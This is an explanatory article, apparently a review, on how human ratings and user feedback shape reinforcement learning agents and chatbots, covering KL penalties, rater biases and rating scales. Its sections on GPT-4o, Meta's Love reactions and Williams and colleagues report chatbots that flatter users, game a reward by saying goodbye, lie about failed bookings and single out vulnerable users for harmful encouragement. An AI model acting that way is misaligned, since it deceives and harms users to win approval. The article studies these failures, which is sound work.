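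The robot now prefers the careful route but still often takes the fast one. Its average rating minus the penalty is 0.46, compared with 0.38 if it had not changed and 0.20 if it always took the careful route. With β = 5, the probabilities would barely change, to 0.67 for the fast route and 0.33 for the careful one. With β = 0.1, the robot would take the careful route more than 99% of the time.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward. Advise, the policy-shaping algorithm from the simulations, has the same form, with its environment-reward policy in place of π₀, its count of "right" minus "wrong" labels in place of r, and 1/ln(C/(1 − C)) in place of β. Choosing β therefore also means deciding how much to trust the raters. A rater who is right 80% of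 the time corresponds to a β of 0.72, and one who guesses corresponds to an infinite β.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows step by step that the same derivation works when r is the reward for a whole sequence of actions. Practical algorithms only approximate the solution.

Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the result, because it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, but the spread of the ratings matters. If the raters had used half as much of the scale and given 0.35 and 0.65, the robot would have ended with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 and still preferred the fast route. The penalty limits how far a consistent rating error can move the policy, but it doesn't correct the error, and it limits useful corrections just as much. An action that the starting policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however highly people would have rated it.

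### Does the penalty prevent forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models on maths, science and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They then tested how much worse the models had become at other tasks. The further a model had moved from its starting policy on the new task, measured by KL divergence, the more it had forgotten. In the language models, a curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

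This suggests that a KL penalty should help, but the models trained by reinforcement learning forgot little without one. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained language models with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it. The results were similar, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Both teams think reinforcement learning limits forgetting mostly because it uses the model's own outputs, so each update adjusts behavior the model already tends to show.

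However, learning from its own behaviour did not protect the NetHack agent, which rarely got past the first level and so had little chance to practise the skills it needed later. The choice of states on which the designer measures the distance also matters. In NetHack, the most effective penalty applied to the states the agent was currently visiting. The same penalty failed completely on the robot arm because it held the arm to its old policy in the first two jobs, which that policy had never learned.

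The language-model experiments also used automatic checks of correct answers as the reward. A reward model trained on human ratings is easier to exploit, because it can give high scores to unfamiliar behaviour that people would dislike. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy helps keep the agent close to behaviour that people have rated. So although the evidence suggests that the penalty adds little protection against forgetting, designers may still need it when they train on human feedback.

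### DeepMind's agents, trained on marks of progress

DeepMind tested human feedback on a pretrained agent in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The agent operated in a simulated 3D house, where a person might tell it to put a tissue roll in the bath or ask it the colour of a toy. It had learned by imitating recordings of people doing such tasks for each other.

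People then watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent, or a person doing the same job, moved towards the goal or away from it. The marks were binary, not scores on a scale or comparisons between clips. Raters made about 14 marks per five-minute episode, and the researchers collected 5.1 million in total. Pretraining can reduce the number of ratings an agent needs, but open-ended tasks can still require a very large number.

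To learn from the marks, the researchers applied the Bradley-Terry model to two moments in the same episode. If a rater marked progress between them, the later moment counted as preferred, and if the rater marked a setback, the earlier one did. A neural network learned a score U for each moment, and the reward for a step was the change in that score:

r = U(next moment) − U(current moment)

This resembles potential-based shaping without discounting. An agent that repeatedly picks up and drops the same object therefore gains nothing, as long as the network gives the same score each time the object is back on the floor. But the shaping theorem offers no guarantee here, because the agent had no environment reward.

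During reinforcement learning, the researchers kept training the agent to imitate the human recordings, which served the same purpose as a penalty for leaving the starting policy. In live tests, people judged 89% of the agent's interactions successful, about 92% of the rate for human players in the same role (the paper also gives 93%). The agent did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone. On a test of placing one object next to another, further imitation training had stopped helping, but reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate.

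The researchers also trained agents on programmed rewards for six simple tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on people's varied requests. The experiment shows that human feedback can improve a pretrained agent, but it does not measure the value of combining human marks with programmed rewards, because the researchers did not test the two together.

The human-reward model was useful only for behaviour similar to what raters had seen, so in a separate test on building towers, the researchers collected new marks after the agent improved, updated the model and trained again. The second round produced a better agent than the first, and this agent scored higher than people on the test. The researchers also warn that marks of immediate progress may make an agent short-sighted, because some tasks require a step that looks like a setback.

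### A robot that learns from both rewards

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (October 2026) combined human feedback with environment rewards to train a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A pretrained policy or a route planner produced pairs of clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. People made 350 comparisons, choosing the better clip in each pair and ticking reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", but gave no ratings. Nayak and colleagues do not say whether the final agent started from the pretrained policy, so the study is better evidence about combining rewards than about further training.

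They fitted a human-reward model to the answers and then stopped updating it. After putting its predictions and the environment reward on a common scale, they added the predictions to the environment reward with a weight λ. With λ = 0.2, the robot succeeded in 77.5% of its runs, compared with 67.5% on the environment reward alone. The environment reward already included a bonus for progress and a penalty for coming close to obstacles, so people's preferences apparently helped even though the programmer had described the task in some detail.

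The gain depended on how the researchers fitted the model. A version that learned only from people's choices gave success rates of 65.0% and 66.7% at the two weights tested, no better than the environment reward alone. In a blind test, three people chose that version's routes in only 23% and 33% of comparisons. Adding a rule that discouraged large rewards and sudden changes between steps raised the success rates to between 75% and 82%, and people chose the resulting routes in 68% and 82% of comparisons. The reason tags helped without this rule but brought no consistent further gain with it.

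This result fits the Bradley-Terry model, which learns from differences between clips, so many step-by-step rewards can explain the same choices. But when a designer adds those rewards to an environment reward, their size and timing affect what the agent does. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the tests covered only four obstacle layouts. The main figure of 77.5% also doesn't match the result for any of the four versions the researchers compared at the same weight.

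### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

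OpenAI first trains a pretrained model to imitate good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules for the model, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is binary, and the users who give it are usually trying to get help with something, not to train a model.

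OpenAI believes that the combined changes in the update weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while thumbs ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, even though the main signal still favours the honest answer and nobody has told the model to flatter.

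OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. Its user trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things. A trial that uses the same kind of feedback as the training is poorly suited to revealing that this feedback rewards the wrong behaviour.

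This one case shows that an update that includes a reward signal from users can make a major product worse, and that normal testing can miss the problem. It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI did not report the weight it gave the ratings or a comparison of versions with and without them, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is compatible with the later explanation but no more specific.

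### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Meta ran the comparison missing from the GPT-4o case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can add to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a human-reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart.

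They then trained three versions of a chatbot, each starting from a Llama 3 model that had already learned to follow instructions. All three used a KL penalty and the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
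|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies at the highest weight, an increase that was real but small in absolute terms. The replies became more cheerful. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions and, at the highest weight, sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people often gave a heart to end a pleasant conversation. The human-reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot exploited it.

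The versions differed in only one weight, so this is much stronger evidence than the GPT-4o case that rewarding user approval changes a chatbot's behaviour. It also shows that exploitation can occur despite a KL penalty and two other reward signals. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% while the models stayed helpful and safe, but the version with the 28% gain lost the most helpfulness. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply is also very helpful, but they did not test this.

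### When approval is the goal

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns mainly from approval. They started with models that had already been through safety training and had other language models play the users and give thumbs up or down. They chose four situations in which they expected trouble, including conversations about personal problems and attempts to book a ticket when the booking tool was broken.

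Within a few rounds, the chatbots learned harmful ways to win approval. They encouraged drug use when a simulated user wanted them to and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2% in the conversations about personal problems. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. An average over all users could easily hide such behaviour.

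Safety measures worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples had little effect on the personal conversations, even when those examples made up to three-quarters of the training data. In the booking task, the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change.

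No real people took part, so the experiments cannot show how often real users reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusions hold even if only a small minority do. Unlike the systems at OpenAI and Meta, their basic setup had no separate reward for helpfulness or safety, so it shows which behaviour approval can encourage when nothing else in the reward discourages it.

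### How a chatbot's other rewards differ from an environment reward

A chatbot's helpfulness and safety rewards partly serve as an environment reward. They score every answer during training without waiting for a user, and they can outweigh misleading user feedback. The mathematics is also the same. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that one KL-penalized objective covers both rewards fitted to human preferences and automatic checks of correctness, with only the source of the reward differing.

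The source of each reward matters when the rewards disagree. A program can check a sum or run code, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer. Meta's helpfulness reward came from a model fitted to comparisons by paid annotators, so combining it with hearts from users combines two sets of human judgements. If annotators and users both prefer confident or flattering answers, both rewards will have the same error and neither will correct it.

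A chatbot's answer can also change what users believe about their booking before they press thumbs up, so the chatbot can get a better rating by misleading them. In the corridor, by contrast, the agent cannot change the rule that gives it 10 points at the goal.

Knox and Stone could let the influence of human ratings fade because Mountain Car had a correct reward from which the agent could keep learning. Chatbots have such a reward for arithmetic, but not for questions such as whether to leave a job.

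## Experiments on how people's ratings go wrong

If no correct environment reward takes over from people's ratings, the agent keeps the errors it learned from them. More ratings can average out random errors, as they did in the simulations, but not errors that repeat.

Suppose a clip deserves 6 out of 10, and people's ratings of it scatter around 6 with a standard deviation of 2. If their errors are independent, the average of n ratings has a standard deviation of 2/√n, so 16 ratings bring it down to 0.5. Now suppose that everyone also rates the clip 1 point too low. The average of 16 ratings still has a standard deviation of 0.5, but it now centres on 5, and 1,600 ratings would only settle it more firmly at 5. In general,

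expected squared error = bias² + σ²/n

where σ is the standard deviation of a single rating. Extra ratings shrink only the second term.

The bias matters most if it changes which of two clips looks better. Suppose a second clip deserves 5.5 and raters judge it without bias. Collecting more ratings then makes the algorithm more likely to put the clips in the wrong order. If the random errors follow a bell curve, the second clip wrongly comes out ahead 57% of the time with one rating each, 76% with 16 and 96% with 100.

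Using more raters helps only if their biases differ. Researchers have therefore looked for habits that many people share.

### Teaching a robot to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot learned by Q-learning, a standard way to estimate Q-values from rewards. Participants could send a reward between −1 and +1 with the mouse at any time, and the program gave −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. All but one participant succeeded.

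Participants could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The researchers added this feature to find out what people meant by their rewards. The algorithm did not use the clicks and credited every reward to what Sophie had just done.

Many participants were trying to tell Sophie what to do next, although the instructions described the rewards as feedback. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the last object Sophie had used. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything with the object that deserved a reward, so the researchers concluded that the participants were telling her to use it.

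Q-learning wrongly treats such a message as a rating of the action Sophie just took. Suppose she has just put the spoon back on the shelf, all her Q-values are zero, and a participant gives the empty bowl +1. With the study's learning rate of 0.3, the Q-value of putting the spoon back rises to 0.3, while the Q-value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. The participant's advice was sensible, but repeating it would only raise the Q-value of the wrong action further.

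On average, 69.8% of each person's rewards were positive. Sophie's improvement can't fully explain this, because most people already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, before she had learned much. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her. Some participants said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. People may also have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

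Participants also changed their approach as they learned how Sophie worked. The number of rewards per action averaged 0.77 overall and rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to decline. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping. Many also tried the object rewards early on but stopped after noticing that they made no special difference. Both changes would cause errors in an algorithm that assumes a fixed relationship between behaviour and reward.

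The study shows that these habits exist, but not how common they are among ordinary users. The group was small, and its members rated their machine-learning experience at 3.7 out of 7 on average. A software fault also interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

In a follow-up paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes to the learner: a separate channel for guidance, behaviour that makes its learning easier to see, and a response to errors. For example, undoing the last action after a negative reward would show people that the robot had received their feedback. A separate guidance channel removes the cause of the misunderstanding, because people no longer have to use one signal for two purposes. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, followed up the finding that people use praise and punishment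 differently.

### Cobot and users who stop rewarding good behaviour

The kitchen sessions were short and paid, whereas *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, studied feedback that people could give over months with no obligation. Cobot was a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, commenting on the mood in the room, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish", and the program also counted playful commands such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker feedback.

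Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, or about one in 20. The feedback came from 254 users, but 218 of them responded to 20 actions or fewer. One user, whom the researchers call User M, gave 19% of the feedback. Isbell and colleagues had expected some users to give much more feedback than others, so they trained a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of the users in the room.

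Cobot learned what its keenest users wanted even though its average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that an agent was getting worse. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for User M chose them 99% of the time. User S preferred comments on the mood, and its policy for User S chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% if Cobot had chosen at random. Both users gave less feedback as the experiment went on. Total feedback, counting both rewards and punishments, also fell, so the decline in average reward doesn't simply reflect more punishment.

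Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or punishing occasional mistakes, which fits the two keenest users well. The other is that users may have grown bored, because novelty mattered a great deal in LambdaMOO. The evidence for boredom is weaker, since it comes mainly from the researchers' own experience of the community and boredom was hard to measure.

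Silence from satisfied users can mislead a learning algorithm. If a user gives +1 to half of Cobot's good actions at first and to a tenth of them later, the average reward for the same action falls from 0.5 to 0.1. An algorithm that averages rewards would then start to prefer another action that averages 0.2. COACH does not change the policy when a user is silent. Counting silence as approval helped in the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues. It would suit users like M and S, but not users who had lost interest.

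### Contrast effects

People also rate an item lower after a good one and higher after a bad one, which is called a contrast effect. Earlier studies had found this effect among Olympic judges, essay markers and investors. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it also occurs when people rate reinforcement learning agents.

The researchers recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for six trials of 150 people each. Everyone watched two recordings of an agent playing an Atari game and rated each one on a five-point scale labelled "Terrible", "Poor", "Average", "Good" and "Excellent". They received no further guidance on how to rate. In most trials the researchers hid the game's score, because people who train agents in practice often have no objective measure of performance.

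The target recording showed a middling agent that scored 40–60% of what a fully trained agent could. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. Before the target, one group watched a weak agent, which scored about 10% of the maximum, and another watched a strong agent, which scored 100%. The control group watched two recordings of middling agents. The researchers used its ratings of the first recording as the standard, because participants gave them before they had anything to compare it with.

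In all three games, people rated the target higher after watching a recording of a weak agent and lower after watching a strong one. If the paper's test statistics are values of Mann-Whitney's U, from a common test for ranked data, they give a rough idea of how large the effect was. On that assumption, the table shows the chance that a random person in the weak-agent group gave a higher rating than a random person in the control group, and the chance that a random person in the strong-agent group gave a lower one. Ties count as half. Both figures would be about 50% if the previous recording made no difference.

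| Trial | Higher after a weak agent | Lower after a strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 66% | 66% |
| Beam Rider | 67% | 63% |
| Breakout | 69% | 64% |
| Pong, score visible | 73% | 55% |
| Pong, target from 60% of the way through training | 63% | 64% |
| Pong, target from 80% of the way through training | 56% | 55% |

Neither the labels on the scale nor showing the score prevented the error. With the score visible, people still rated the target much higher after a weak agent. The effect of a strong agent was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.0687). Showing the score may have reduced the strong agent's effect, but the researchers did not directly test the difference between the two Pong trials.

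In the first Pong trial, the target came from 40% of the way through the agent's training. The effect was still significant with a target from 60%, but not with one from 80%. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that people could hardly tell the 80% target from the strong agent. That can't explain why the weak agent's effect also shrank, because the difference between the target and the weak agent had grown. People may need a comparison less when an agent is clearly good. If so, people who rate a pretrained agent would be less prone to this error, but Ramesh and colleagues didn't test that.

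These results are fairly strong evidence of a contrast effect, because the researchers assigned people at random and the effect appeared in three games and in both directions. They excluded people who failed questions about the task and the game, and the group sizes in their tests add up to 658, roughly three-quarters of the 900. The experiment tested the effect of only one preceding recording, so it can't show whether the effect builds up over a long session.

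The shift may also not always be a mistake. Someone who has just seen an excellent game of Pong knows better what "Excellent" should mean, and may be right to rate the middling agent lower. But the shift still causes errors in an algorithm that treats a 3 as the same reward throughout training.

### Why an improving agent brings out the error

If raters saw clips in random order, contrast effects would do little lasting harm. Suppose each rating equals the clip's true quality plus half of the change from the previous clip:

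rating = qₜ + ½(qₜ − qₜ₋₁)

When clips are shown in random order, the average quality of the previous clip is the overall mean, m. A clip of quality q therefore gets an average rating of 1.5q − 0.5m. This stretches the scale, but better clips still get higher ratings, and the rest of the error averages out.

A learning agent doesn't produce clips in random order. Suppose their quality rises through 2, 4, 6 and 8 and then stays at 8. From the second clip on, the ratings are 5, 7, 9 and 8. The last two clips are equally good, but the final one gets a lower rating because the agent has stopped improving. The algorithm could take this as a sign that the agent's latest behaviour is worse.

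Agents also improve unevenly, with good spells followed by relapses. Suppose four successive clips have quality 5, 5, 8 and 6, and the last three are rated 5, 9.5 and 5. The last clip is better than the second, but both get a 5, so the ratings don't show the improvement. Without the good spell in between, the last clip would have got 6.5. Since the ratings also change how the agent behaves next, each error can affect later comparisons.

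A designer could record clips and shuffle them before anyone rates them. Contrast effects would then no longer be linked to the agent's progress, but the agent could no longer learn from people live.

### How much damage did the simulated error do?

To estimate the damage, Ramesh and colleagues simulated a rater that became harder to please as the agent's best score rose. The program multiplied each environment reward by a number that started at 1 and shrank towards 0, either linearly or exponentially. It updated this number once halfway through training, every 2 million steps, or whenever the agent set a new high score. In Pong, which also has penalties, the rater punished mistakes lightly at first and more heavily later.

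The table gives average performance over the last million of 10 million training steps, measured by the game's true reward.

| How the simulated rater reduced rewards | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Once, halfway, in a straight line | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Once, halfway, exponentially | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
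| Every 2 million steps, in a straight line | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1107.0 |
| Every 2 million steps, exponentially | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| At every new high score, in a straight line | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
| At every new high score, exponentially | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

The paper's headline loss of up to 98% matches the worst results in Breakout, such as the fall from 24.2 to 0.4. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that frequent changes and steep ones do the most harm. But a single straight-line reduction halfway through training improved the result in all four games and doubled it in Beam Rider. Either these agents were very sensitive to the size of their rewards, or results varied a lot from run to run.

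The 98% figure also doesn't measure the harm from the contrast effect that the researchers found in people. Their participants rated a recording higher after a bad one and lower after a good one. The simulated rater instead reacted to the best score so far and, apart from the penalties in Pong, only reduced rewards. At any given moment it multiplied all positive rewards by the same number, so it never scored a worse action above a better one. The simulation shows that a drifting reward scale can ruin learning. A closer test of the contrast effect would shift simulated ratings as the participants did, by about the same amount.

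Ramesh and colleagues point out that contrast effects are predictable, so a statistical model might be able to subtract them. They also point out that awareness and experience can weaken these effects. They did not test either remedy with people rating agents.

### Pref-GUIDE: comparing scores given seconds apart

If a rater's standards drift slowly, two scores given within a few seconds of each other should still be comparable. *Pref-GUIDE* uses this idea to improve the human-reward model that takes over when the person leaves. The researchers used only the existing ratings from the 50 people who had trained GUIDE agents, and first checked them for inconsistency. They used an image-recognition network to find clips that looked alike. Similar clips often had very different scores, especially in the two mazes, and so did some near-identical clips from different points in a session.

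The first version of the method, Pref-GUIDE Individual, works with one rater at a time:

1. Take ten consecutive clips and their scores, which cover 5 seconds of rating.
2. Compare every clip with every other one in this window. This gives 45 pairs, and the clip with the higher score wins each pair.
3. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), record "no preference".
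4. Move the window along and repeat.
5. Fit a human-reward model to all these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, and use its predictions as reward once the person has gone.

Suppose that early in a session a rater gives 0.2 to an agent that stands still and 0.6 to one that explores. Later the rater expects more, and gives −0.5 for exploring and 0.1 for heading straight to the treasure. GUIDE's original network learns to predict the scores themselves. If both scores for exploring are equally common, it will predict about 0.05 for exploring, 0.1 for heading to the treasure and 0.2 for standing still, so the worst behaviour gets the highest prediction. The comparisons within each window give the right order, because exploring scored higher than standing still in the early window and heading to the treasure scored higher than exploring in the later one.

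The second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, fits a separate model to each person's comparisons, then has all 50 models vote on each pair of clips. If 40 of them vote for the first clip, the label for that pair is about 0.8 rather than 1. A final model learns from these labels.

To compare the methods, the researchers continued training the agents from the point where people stopped rating them, for another 15 minutes in bowling or 50 minutes in the mazes. Because the agents started from the same point, this is a good test of the human-reward models. With scores from the 15 raters who had done best on GUIDE's cognitive tests, the Individual version beat GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50 raters, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze. Voting gave the best results of the three methods with either group. In both mazes, it beat the expert-written reward that Zhang and colleagues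 had treated as GUIDE's upper limit.

Removing either the short window or the "no preference" rule from the Individual version lowered performance. Fitting a single model to everyone's pooled scores worked well in bowling, but Voting did better in the mazes. The 15 people with the lowest cognitive scores supplied 29–30% of the winning votes, almost exactly their share of the group, so their models agreed with the majority about as often as other people's did. Voting therefore probably helped by averaging out individual quirks rather than by outvoting a group of poor raters.

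The method removes constant harshness or generosity, because adding the same amount to both scores does not change which is higher. It also removes most slow drift, but not contrast effects, which can occur within 5 seconds. In the example with clips of quality 5, 8 and 6, the first and last clips both got a score of 5, so the method would record no preference between them. Reaction time remains a problem, as in GUIDE. If a rater is one second slower than the software assumes, the software applies every score two half-second clips too late.

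Voting reduces only the errors that differ between people. If each rater has a personal bias with a standard deviation of 1, averaging the scores of 50 raters reduces that standard deviation to 0.14 but leaves a shared bias of −1 unchanged. If most people use rewards to suggest the next action, as in the kitchen study, the majority vote will reflect the same misunderstanding.

### Adaptive learning from scores

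*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* also turns scores into comparisons, but it compares episodes from the whole of training. Users give each complete episode a score from 0 to 10. The algorithm can compare any two scored episodes, so 300 scores yield 44,850 pairs.

With that many pairs, some will be in the wrong order, especially when the scores are close. So the algorithm makes each label less certain when the two scores are closer. If sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores, it first computes

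α = 1 / (|sᵢ − sⱼ| + 2)²

and then gives the higher-scoring episode a label of 1 − α/2. If the scores are 9 and 5, α is 1/36 and the label is 0.99. If they are 6 and 5, α is 1/9 and the label is 0.94. The human-reward model then learns to predict these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. A label below 1 lets it settle for a smaller difference between the two episodes, so a mistaken comparison does less damage.

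The researchers say the label approaches 0.5, meaning no preference, when the scores are similar. But with their setting of 2 in the formula, the label never falls below 0.875, so even a half-point difference counts as strong evidence. Pref-GUIDE's "no preference" rule is more cautious.

The algorithm also uses high-scoring episodes in comparisons more often, so that the model learns what good behaviour looks like. It picks each episode with a probability proportional to the cube of its score, so an episode scored 10 is eight times as likely to be picked as one scored 5.

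To test how well the method copes with errors, the researchers added random noise to a simulated rater's scores and rounded them to the nearest half point. They tried two noise levels, with standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.9. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well the noisy scores preserved the true order. The value was about 0.8 at the lower noise level and 0.65 at the higher one. If there were no ties, this would mean that roughly 90% and 83% of pairs were in the right order.

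The experiments compared labels treated as certain, labels softened by a fixed amount, and the adaptive labels. For a robot arm pressing a button, adaptive labels worked best at both noise levels. For a running robot, they worked best at the lower noise level but were no better than labels treated as certain at the higher one. With only three runs per condition, small differences may be due to chance.

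All the errors in these tests were random and independent, so the tests don't measure the effect of bias. The formula can't detect bias, and it gives the wrong answer more weight as the bias grows. Suppose an episode that deserves a 6 gets a 5 because it followed an excellent one, and another that deserves a 5 gets a 6 because it followed a terrible one. The algorithm then gives the worse episode a label of 0.94.

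Comparing scores across the whole session also does not remove drift. The method relies on users to correct it by viewing earlier episodes beside each new one and revising old scores. This could also reduce contrast effects, since users can compare each new episode with more than just the previous one. But the researchers did not test how much the display helped. The paper also gives the number of human users as two in one place and four in another.

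### Checking people's input against the environment reward

Neither correction can detect an error that everyone makes all the time, because both use only the ratings. An agent that also receives an environment reward can check people's input against its own experience. *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that does this with advice about actions. The robot announces what it plans to do, and the person can reject the plan or suggest something else. The person can also rate an action afterwards as good or bad. The robot learns Q-values from the environment reward and from any subgoals the person sets. After an initial phase, it starts to question advice that contradicts what it has learned.

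Koert and colleagues had twenty people without relevant experience try a robot on two tasks, and designed the second so that some of the human input would be wrong. They report that human input sped up learning in both tasks, even when part of it was incorrect.

Questioning people's input makes sense only if the environment reward is right. In the boat race, raters who objected to collecting targets would have been correct, even though they would have contradicted what the agent had learned. Some people in the study also disliked being questioned, and not everyone accepted the robot's suggestions, particularly if they did not understand how it learned or why it disagreed with them.

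## Experiments on the rating scale

The rating scale can cause errors even when people judge the agent correctly. A designer has to choose the scale before collecting ratings, then decide how to turn each score into a human reward.

### What a bounded scale does

A bounded scale limits the damage that one rating can do. If 20 people rate a clip from 0 to 10, a careless or malicious rater can move the average by at most half a point. If people could type any number, a single 1,000 would move it by about 50. The scale doesn't limit the sum of the ratings, so even small scores can add up and create the reward loops described in the theory section.

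The designer of a rating scale has to decide where it starts and ends, which score counts as neutral, how to label the scores and how many levels to offer. A rater who thinks of school marks may use 5 out of 10 for a failure, while the software treats it as neutral. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) also point out in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* that people may not see the distance from 3 to 5 as the same as the distance from 5 to 7.

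A bounded scale also leaves no room to reward further improvement once an agent has earned the top score. Suppose a rater gives a 10 the first time an agent finds the treasure in a maze. If the agent later finds it in half the time, the rater can only give another 10. This is likely to happen sooner with a pretrained agent, which starts nearer the top of the scale. The simulated raters in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* have a similar limit. The software divides the range of returns in a sample of clips into ten equal bands, so a clip that beats the whole sample can only go in the top band. The software can redraw the bands as the agent improves, but then a 7 covers a different range of returns than before.

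Even random errors stop cancelling out at the ends of the scale. Suppose a rater's error is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1. A clip that deserves a 9 gets an 8, 9 or 10 equally often, which averages 9. A clip that deserves a 10 gets a 9 a third of the time and a 10 otherwise, because the rater can't give an 11, so it averages 9.67. The gap between the two clips shrinks from 1 to 0.67, and collecting more ratings will not restore it.

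### Converting scores from different raters

Suppose two people rate the same three clips. They agree on the order and on the gaps between the clips, but one gives every clip a higher score.

| Conversion | Generous rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 8, 10 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Subtract the midpoint, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | −3, −1, 1 |
| Subtract the rater's own average | −2, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 2 |

Subtracting the midpoint leaves the two raters' scores 4 points apart. The generous rater seems to approve of all three clips, while the strict rater seems to approve of only one. An algorithm that pooled these scores would treat the generous rater's worst clip and the strict rater's best clip as equally good.

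Subtracting each rater's average removes the difference between their averages, which is right if they saw the same clips. But if the rater with the higher average watched a better agent, the subtraction hides a real difference. The worst of three good clips would get −2, and the best of three poor clips would get +2. A designer can't tell from the scores alone whether a high average comes from a generous rater or a good agent, but could ask everyone to rate a few of the same clips first and use the difference in those ratings to adjust the later ones. This works as long as the raters' standards stay the same.

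The problem also arises with a single rater when the agent improves. If the software subtracts the average of recent ratings, a clip that got a positive human reward early on may get zero once the agent behaves that way every time. This suits COACH, which requires only feedback on whether an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour, but not a human-reward model that relies on the same behaviour getting the same score throughout.

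### Rating the same clips twice

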